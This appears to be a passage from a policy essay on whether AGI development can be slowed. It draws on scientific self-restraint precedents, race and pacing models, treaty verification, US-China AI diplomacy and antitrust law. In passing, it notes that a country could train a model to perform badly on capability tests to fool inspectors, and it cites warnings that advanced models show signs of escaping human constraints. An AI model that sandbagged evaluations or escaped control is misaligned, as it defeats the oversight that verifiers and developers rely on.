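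Szilard then nearly succeeded. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had first answered his plea for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to go along with the majority, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Two prominent British physicists and a team in Washington promised support. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed.

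Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the plan. His team also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr might have been more persuasive. A mistaken American press release had convinced the French that the secret was out. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began official research.

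Szilard had failed to stop physicists from publishing on fission, but French, British and German scientists stopped after war broke out in September 1939. In America, Szilard withheld his own reactor calculations and persuaded others to hold back papers. One of these papers, by Louis Turner of Princeton, described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realize it. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without any government order and about a year and a half before the country entered the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), from the institute that later drafted the AI treaty, credits Szilard with getting many sensitive results withheld and encouraging others to do the same.

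But these physicists restricted only the publication of their research. Szilard was pressing the American government to support fission work at the same time, because he feared a German bomb. This makes the episode a poor precedent for slowing a technology down, though a good one for keeping ideas from a rival.

### The graphite number and the missing articles

The most valuable result the Americans withheld may have been a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, found that carbon absorbs so few that graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed to when a senior colleague asked too.

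In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in German graphite and concluded that carbon was hardly usable. Germany turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought publishing the American measurement of neutron absorption might have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, doubt the popular story that Germany lost its chance through Bothe's mistake. They recalculated both countries' measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite absorbed neutrons nearly twice as strongly as the best American graphite, mainly because it contained more boron. American manufacturers had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, while Germany's imports of American coke had ended in January 1940. Bothe did wrongly attribute the boron's absorption to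 the carbon, because the boron escaped when he burned a sample to measure its impurities, but he was right that his graphite was impractical.

If this is right, keeping Fermi's figure secret probably mattered less than the lack of coke. The Germans would have learned from the figure that purer graphite was worth looking for, so withholding it may have helped a little. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months, and the German programme still gave up on graphite.

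The halt in publication also drew attention to the research. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Western work, so the letter wasn't the only reason for the Soviet programme. Still, if an AI company suddenly stops publishing about a promising method, its rivals may infer that the method works.

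### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. Several signatories were leaders in the field.

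The moratorium lasted about seven months, and there is no record of anyone openly defying it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in June 1976. It began to relax them within three years, as experience reduced fears about the research.

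The rules seem to have redirected research more than they delayed it. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work at a high-security laboratory in England. The start-up Genentech and its partners succeeded first by building the gene chemically, a method the rules restricted much less. Human insulin reached patients in 1982. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, also broke the rules in 1977 by using a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. They then said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

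The Soviet Union secretly committed a much worse breach. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government, which had signed the treaty against biological weapons, was using genetic engineering to develop such weapons.

Scientists could say what would end Berg's moratorium, which is an advantage that most proposals to pause AI research lack. They needed laboratories and bacteria that would contain a mistake, and they could test both. The moratorium also delayed their work by less than a year.

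### Dangerous viruses, 2012 to 2025

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended it to about a year while governments worked on rules. Journals published both teams' existing results in the middle of the pause.

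In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. It didn't need researchers' agreement because the government funded the work. The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted about half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such proposals individually. The government had also asked privately funded researchers to pause, but it couldn't force them to, and the pause didn't bind other countries.

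In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it at home until a new policy was ready. The order set a 120-day deadline for that policy, which officials missed.

No one has a good measure of how much science any of these pauses delayed. The exemptions show that the forbidden experiments were hard to define, because scientists developing vaccines or tracking new strains sometimes use the same methods as those making a virus more transmissible. A halt to AGI research would face the same problem, probably in a worse form, because general-purpose training methods have far more uses than a technique for adapting flu to ferrets.

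### Edited babies

A change to an embryo's genes can pass to every later generation. The editing tool CRISPR made such changes fairly easy, and in early 2015 two groups of scientists published warnings. That December, the American, British and Chinese science academies convened a summit. Its organizers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad social agreement. They did not call for a halt to laboratory research.

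The restraint lasted about three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but nobody had alerted the public. Other scientists condemned him at once, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child was born in 2019, and nobody had announced another by late 2025.

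In May 2025 three organizations representing cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Within months Preventive, a start-up whose reported backers include Sam Altman, had raised $30 million to research embryo editing, and another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, was planning similar work. Both said they would start in the laboratory. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. About 75 countries prohibit such pregnancies, but a company could look for a country that allows them.

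The research itself continued. Scientists in several countries have edited human embryos that they never intended to implant, and each improvement in the technique makes it easier to take the forbidden step of implanting one. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead, so until recently few people had much to gain by breaking the rule. If companies come to believe they can sell enhancements as well as disease prevention, the rule will be harder to uphold.

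### Mirror life

Mirror life is the case in which scientists have called for restraint at the earliest stage of research. Most molecules in living things can come in left- and right-handed versions, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism and natural predators might be unable to digest it, so an escaped strain could kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. They recommended that nobody create one and that funders make clear they will not support attempts. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

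Nobody could build a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought it was probably at least a decade away. In 2025 a bioethics committee of UNESCO recommended a global moratorium. Participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester that year largely agreed about the organism, but much less about the steps towards it. A mirror ribosome, for example, could mass-produce mirror proteins for long-lasting drugs, but would bring a mirror cell much closer.

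It is too early to call this a success, since nobody has yet had the chance to defect. Stopping was also easy because there were no products to withdraw and few careers to end, whereas AI research has long had products and many careers that depend on it.

### How much did the stem-cell limits cost?

The best measurement of deliberate restraint comes from research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still create new lines with private or state money, but had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

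Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what American scientists would have done without the limits. They took 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy and counted how often later American and foreign papers cited them. A falling American share could mean that science was growing faster abroad, so they also counted citations for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field had also become popular in 1998 after an American breakthrough, but it had no special funding limits. If America's position worsened in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

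| Period | American follow-up research, relative to other countries and to the comparison field |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically detectable gap |

In 2002 and 2003, American scientists produced about 41 follow-up papers for every 100 that the comparison predicted. Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35–40%, some of which may reflect uncertainty about the policy rather than the policy itself. Scientists with rich donors or collaborators abroad found ways around the limits. The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers with foreign co-authors dipped only in 2001.

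*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers published on these cells from 1999 to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because few papers appeared before 2004, so a total that runs to 2010 mostly reflects the years after the recovery.

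Vakili and colleagues also provide better evidence about legal bans. Countries with restrictive laws or norms, such as Germany and Italy, produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Countries with permissive rules produced 37% of the RNA interference papers and 54% of the stem cell papers. Restriction therefore reduced stem cell research where it applied, but much of the research seems to have moved elsewhere. In America it moved towards states that funded it, above all California.

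Neither study shows that the world learned about these cells later than it otherwise would have. Furman and colleagues measured how far America fell behind other countries, which could have happened partly because the others sped up. In 2006 and 2007, researchers also learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, without using embryos.

The stem-cell limits delayed research in one country by two or three years, even though the president had restricted only one source of funds and many scientists disagreed with him. A limit on federal grants would slow AGI even less, since the frontier companies are spending their investors' money.

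### Nuclear power and other resisted temptations

The stem-cell limits mostly affected laboratories. AI Impacts, the research group Katja Grace co-founded, has looked for cases with much more money at stake. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

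Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) covers nuclear power in the United States. In the early 1960s local protesters stopped a planned nuclear plant near San Francisco, and their campaign grew into a national movement. The movement never won a ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes when plants were half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Since 1978, American companies have started and finished only two new reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

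Heninger estimates that this costs America tens of billions of dollars a year, and causes thousands or tens of thousands of deaths because other power stations pollute the air. He isn't sure whether activists intended to make reactors unaffordable or regulators had no reason to keep costs down. Italians, by contrast, openly rejected nuclear power in referendums in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and in 2011, after Fukushima.

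These countries mostly held back the use of nuclear power rather than knowledge about it, but limiting its use also limited what they learned. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, and American builders lost that chance. Other countries went ahead. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that China's nuclear generation grew by almost 800% in two decades, from a very low base, while America's stayed flat.

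Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might be worth trillions of dollars a year for a cost of billions. Scientists and activists have nonetheless prevented most outdoor experiments. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this to a taboo among climate scientists, which the editor of a leading climate journal broke in 2006. The number of papers on the subject then grew more than twentyfold in two years. Relying on scientists' norms alone is therefore risky, since one person with enough prestige could end them.

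AI Impacts has its own doubt about these cases. The benefits to society were huge, but it is unclear whether anyone in a position to act could have kept much of them. A power company, for example, can't charge people for the lung disease it prevents. The restraint is less impressive if nobody was strongly tempted.

### Which cases do people remember?

Any list of such cases is biased in both directions. He Jiankui is famous because he broke a rule and announced it. Biologists who followed the rule left little for a historian to find, as does someone who thinks of a dangerous experiment, mentions it to a colleague and drops it. People who conclude from history that restraint always fails are therefore probably missing many early successes.

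Hidden failures make restraint look more effective than it is. The biological weapons treaty looked much more successful than it was until 1989, when Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme from a defector.

Some technologies that seem to have been held back on purpose may not have been. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists candidates that the group has not investigated, including airships and nanotechnology. Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines that Bill Joy feared, most likely because they are very hard to build. Like the lists of multiple discoveries, a list of resisted technologies can't show how often such cases occur.

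A fairer test would look at every serious call for restraint in some period, say 1970 to 2000, and check what happened to each. That study would take a lot of work, and the cases here can't replace it.

### What made restraint hold, and how AGI compares

The cases do suggest four conditions that help. The entries below are judgements, and a specialist might quarrel with some of them.

| Research | Who could do it | Could outsiders see it? | Money to be made | Substitutes |
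|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–1940 | A few leading groups | Editors saw papers before printing | Little at first | None for a bomb |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small field | Only partly | Little yet | Weakened bacteria, synthetic genes |
| More contagious flu, 2012 | A few teams | Funders saw proposals | Little | Other flu research |
| Edited babies | Many skilled laboratories | Not until a birth | Little until recently | Embryo screening |
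| Nuclear power | Large utilities and states | Yes, for years | A lot, but widely spread | Coal and gas |
| AGI | A handful of leading companies | Large data centres, but not ideas | Enormous | Specialized AI, for some uses |

**Few actors.** AGI meets this condition fairly well, since only a handful of companies are at the frontier, about as many as the groups Szilard needed to persuade. But a small number doesn't guarantee agreement, and one refusal from Paris was enough to defeat his effort. Breit succeeded partly because physicists all published through the same few journals and he needed only the editors' agreement, whereas AI companies can release models without any editor's approval.

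A nuclear reactor is hard to build in secret, but He Jiankui hid his experiment in ordinary clinics and laboratories. AGI research falls somewhere between the two. A big data centre is easy to see, but AI Impacts points out that an outsider may struggle to tell whether it is training an AI model or updating a search engine.

AGI differs most from the successful cases in how much profit is at stake. Berg's colleagues gave up some months of research, and there was no biotechnology industry yet to object. AI companies expect to sell their models to nearly every business, and AI Impacts expects them to be able to keep more of the value they create than anyone could with nuclear power or geoengineering.

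Restraint is easier when people can get most of what they want another way. Specialized systems such as AlphaFold are an alternative to AGI, but they can't replace most human labour, which is what many investors are paying for, and a country worried about its rivals may not settle for them.

In one respect, AGI should be easier to hold back than the technologies people have resisted before. A company that builds an unsafe reactor mainly endangers the people living nearby, but developers who build an unsafe AGI would also endanger themselves, so they should need less altruism to hold back if they believe in the danger. Several leaders of AI companies have asked for a slower pace, much as Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause in 1974.

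The precedents are less encouraging about what happens when someone breaks the rules. Most past restraint was incomplete, but it didn't need to be complete to limit the harm. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so stopping half of them removes about half the problem. He Jiankui's violation of the rule against heritable gene editing affected three children, and the rule survived. If a single misaligned superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a rule that every company but one obeyed might only delay the catastrophe.

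## Can rival companies and states hold back together?

A race that might kill the winner may not have the payoffs of Grace's ordinary arms race, in which each side gains by continuing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that everyone stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think joint restraint is hopeless usually assume these payoffs.

### More teams, more knowledge, more risk

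Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the first formal version of the race argument, "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's care. A team's enmity towards the others measures how much it would mind a rival winning safely.

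Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these average risks of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by being reckless. Knowing how far ahead they are also adds to the danger, because a team with a small lead knows it can take little care without risking defeat. For example, a leader that is 0.1 ahead and takes more than 0.1 of care will lose to a runner-up that takes none.

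Enmity between teams affects the risk more than either. If each of two teams values its rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the risk falls from 50% to zero when they know nothing, and from 67% to 42% when they know everything.

The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other. Real companies can watch a rival for years and slow down or speed up in response, so they can punish cheating.

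### When pacing pays two companies

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add that possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless a firm's capability is above the safety level. If one is, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The firms care only about profits, so any restraint in the model comes from self-interest.

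Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and *b* the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Suppose both firms are level with safety, and that the risk of disaster above that level is a constant *h* per year. If both slow from full speed to *g*, each loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) a year and avoids the risk *h*. Pacing therefore pays both firms more than racing when

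*h* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

With *a* − *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.15. If the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.4 a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.4 − 0.15) = 4 times a firm's current yearly profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.4 − 0.3 + *h*) times that profit, which is 5 times at a risk of *h* = 0.10 but 3.3 times at *h* = 0.20.

An equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, requires more than this joint comparison. When both firms slow down, each recovers part of its loss because its rival slows too. A leading firm that slows alone recovers nothing and loses (1 − *g*)*a*. So there are two thresholds. Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms can't sustain pacing. Above (1 − *g*)*a*, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. Between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When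 the risk grows with the distance above safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into a single "effective hazard" and apply the same thresholds.

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, the thresholds are 0.15 and 0.25:

| Yearly risk above safety | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What the firms may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Race |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.0 | Race or pace |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Pace |

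In the middle row, both firms would earn more by pacing together, but each will keep racing if it expects the other to. This can happen across a wider range of risks when *b* is larger, meaning that a rival's progress does more damage. AI companies that sell nearly interchangeable models to the same customers probably have a large *b*.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9, firms lose little by keeping pace with safety research, and the thresholds fall to 0.03 and 0.05. But starting late makes pacing harder. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader would have to wait a long time and would be exposed to the danger throughout, so in the model it prefers to keep racing. This supports Carlsmith's argument that the means of slowing down should be built early.

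The biggest simplification is that both firms know where the safety level is and how high the risk is above it. Nobody at a real AI company knows either of these things. A company that puts the risk at 0.10 has no reason to join one that puts it at 0.30 in holding back, and the more optimistic company then sets the pace for both.

### When companies hide their newest models

AI companies use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead, and by the time its rival responds, it is too late to take that lead away.

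With the numbers above and a risk of 0.20, pacing is an equilibrium if the delay is at most about 2.6 years. At a risk of 0.16, just above the lower threshold, the longest tolerable delay is about five months. Below 0.15, pacing is not an equilibrium even with complete openness, and above 0.25 it can be one however long the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, which is a strong argument for the evaluators Amodei proposed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but this depends on what the companies can do with the knowledge. A leader becomes less careful if it learns only that a rival is close behind. If it learns that the rival has just broken a promise to go slowly, it can respond, and the prospect of that response may deter the rival from cheating. So evaluators should probably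 tell competitors whether a company is keeping its commitments, but reveal as little as possible about how good its models are.

The model assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI show that a system can endanger people before then. Unreleased systems also help with research, so a real cheat would benefit sooner than the model assumes.

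### Would two states pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that might build superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the paper's model, a state that races moves faster but accepts a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds, while a state that pauses takes no such risk.

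In the harshest version, a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and loss of control costs both states *C*. If *C* is 2, for example, losing control is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Assumption | A mutual pause becomes stable when *C* is above | A mutual race stops being stable when *C* is above |
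|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but who would win is less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the thresholds, each state would pause if it trusted the other to, and race if it didn't, which the paper calls "Trust". Both states race below the lower threshold ("Preemption") and pause above the upper one ("Safe Harmony"). A fourth possibility, "Subversion", can arise when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the state behind sees a chance to overtake.

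A threshold of 1.6 is fairly low. Most people would say that the gap between losing a race and human extinction is much more than 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. If the 15% figure is right, the United States and China are unlikely to be in a prisoner's dilemma. Their problem would be a lack of trust, which diplomacy and inspections can help build.

However, in the paper's "pause", both states proceed carefully and without risk, and one of them still ends up with superintelligence. That is closer to an idealized form of pacing than to a moratorium, so the result supports a moratorium less than the paper's subtitle suggests. The result also depends on what the two governments believe. As evidence that their fears are growing, Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, safety summits and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onwards. These show that officials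 took an interest in the risk, but not that either country's leader thinks losing control would be worse than losing the race.

### An agreement that gets weaker with time

Even if both states want to pause, each has to be able to respond in time if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long they would have. In its scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader's work. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it takes 12 months to close the gap. A follower that had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research would close it in 4.4 months.

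During a pause, neither country's models improve, but Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later goes faster.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Inspectors have to catch a cheat within that time. In Gan's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats while its rival keeps holding back gets 3.2. If the rival finds out in time and restarts, the cheat gets 1.0, the same as in an open race. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

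As the available time shrinks, inspectors need to find cheats faster, which costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months, while Plan A's second pause is supposed to last five years. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least 31.8 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

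These dates are illustrations, as Gan says, because nobody has measured what either government would gain or what monitoring would cost. The mechanism is more convincing. Since the time to catch up shrinks only because compute grows, one remedy would be to stop each country's stock of chips from growing during the pause.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates exactly as the governments in Gan's model do, but one that secretly broke the pause anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. That should worry anyone who thinks one secret success could be fatal. Cutting the chance of escaping detection to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times as much as either country would be willing to pay for.

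Great danger can also weaken an agreement. In one version of Gan's model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. For the first six months, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring deters the rival. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that high risk supports restraint. In their model, a cheat gains only some profit and faces the same disaster, while in Gan's it might win lasting control over the other country. Which model fits depends on whether governments see AGI mainly as a business or as a decisive weapon.

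Gan's simulations also give a reason to seek a joint agreement before imposing strict rules at home. If the leading country caps its monthly risk while the follower races, the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. But the global chance rises from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up when models are most dangerous. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the global chance to 27%. These figures apply only if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower continues its project after that, even a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

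### What inspectors can and cannot show

Gan cites an American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty. It separates three jobs: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding in time. For AI, inspectors are best equipped for the first.

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and measure how much power it uses. They could also check what the chips have been used for. In "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the owner's training records. If a forbidden run used 1% of the chips in a data centre of 100,000, a check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But random checks work only on chips the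 inspectors can reach, so they would not detect training in a hidden building.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that present methods of measuring its capabilities are imprecise. A missile treaty can simply cap the number of missiles, but a limit on the pace of AI progress would require both sides to agree on how much better one model is than another. A country could also train its model to do badly on the tests.

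Inspectors also can't know what ideas a researcher has. Nor can they easily tell whether a permitted model is helping a customer with software or helping its owner design a successor, because both tasks may look like a model writing code.

Verification can also reveal too much, as Carlsmith warned about green-lighting. The nuclear treaties let a country cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. No one has developed an equally good way to protect sensitive information during AI inspections. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also make a country less secure. Gan's model counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, so it probably understates the drawbacks.

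Inspectors could verify a halt to large training runs at known sites fairly well. They would find it much harder to verify a limit on capabilities, and they could hardly verify a ban on research at all without watching the researchers.

### Washington and Beijing

The two governments began with something easier. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". President Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the dialogue is mainly about AI smarter than people. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, and the Chinese one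 just says "AI".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also exchange pre-release testing methods for advanced models before the next meeting, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contains no commitment to slow development. The public statements don't specify who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

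Trump has been much less willing than Xi to go further. Within days of the September summit, he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) lists Washington's limits on selling AI chips to China, which it had tightened shortly before the summit, among the strains on the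 relationship.

Rivals can set up a hotline and still race all-out. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one in June 1963, and it removed no missiles. But less than two months later they signed their first major nuclear agreement, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. If AI follows that pattern, the first real limits will cover what each side can already observe, such as very large data centres.

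China's position is hard to read, but it is more encouraging than the usual accounts of an AI race imply. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

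On the other hand, Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. A country that is behind also has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down. Xi's appeals would be better evidence if China also offered a concession, such as allowing inspections of its data centres.

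Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that a state with a clear lead will be more willing to pause than its rival, because it expects to win anyway. In 2026 the leading state was the more reluctant one. Perhaps Trump thinks the lead is too small to risk, or doubts that China would keep its word. The simplest explanation is that he puts the danger far below 15%. According to reports of the September summit, he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. A government that sees so little danger has no reason to slow down for safety, however good the inspections are.

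On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would limit how fast AI is developed. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and normally works by consensus, so the compact can't go much further than Trump will allow. It could still be useful if it produced shared rules for reporting incidents, since later agreements would need them.

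### May companies agree to slow down?

Companies, unlike states, have to contend with antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade in the United States, and a promise between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that reduce air pollution, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

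Those companies were delaying something that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would say they were delaying something dangerous. But the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that nobody may defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law. AI companies that agreed to limit their pace of development would need almost exactly that defence. Agreements to test models in a certain way, or to warn one another about attacks, are much safer legally because they leave each company free to compete.

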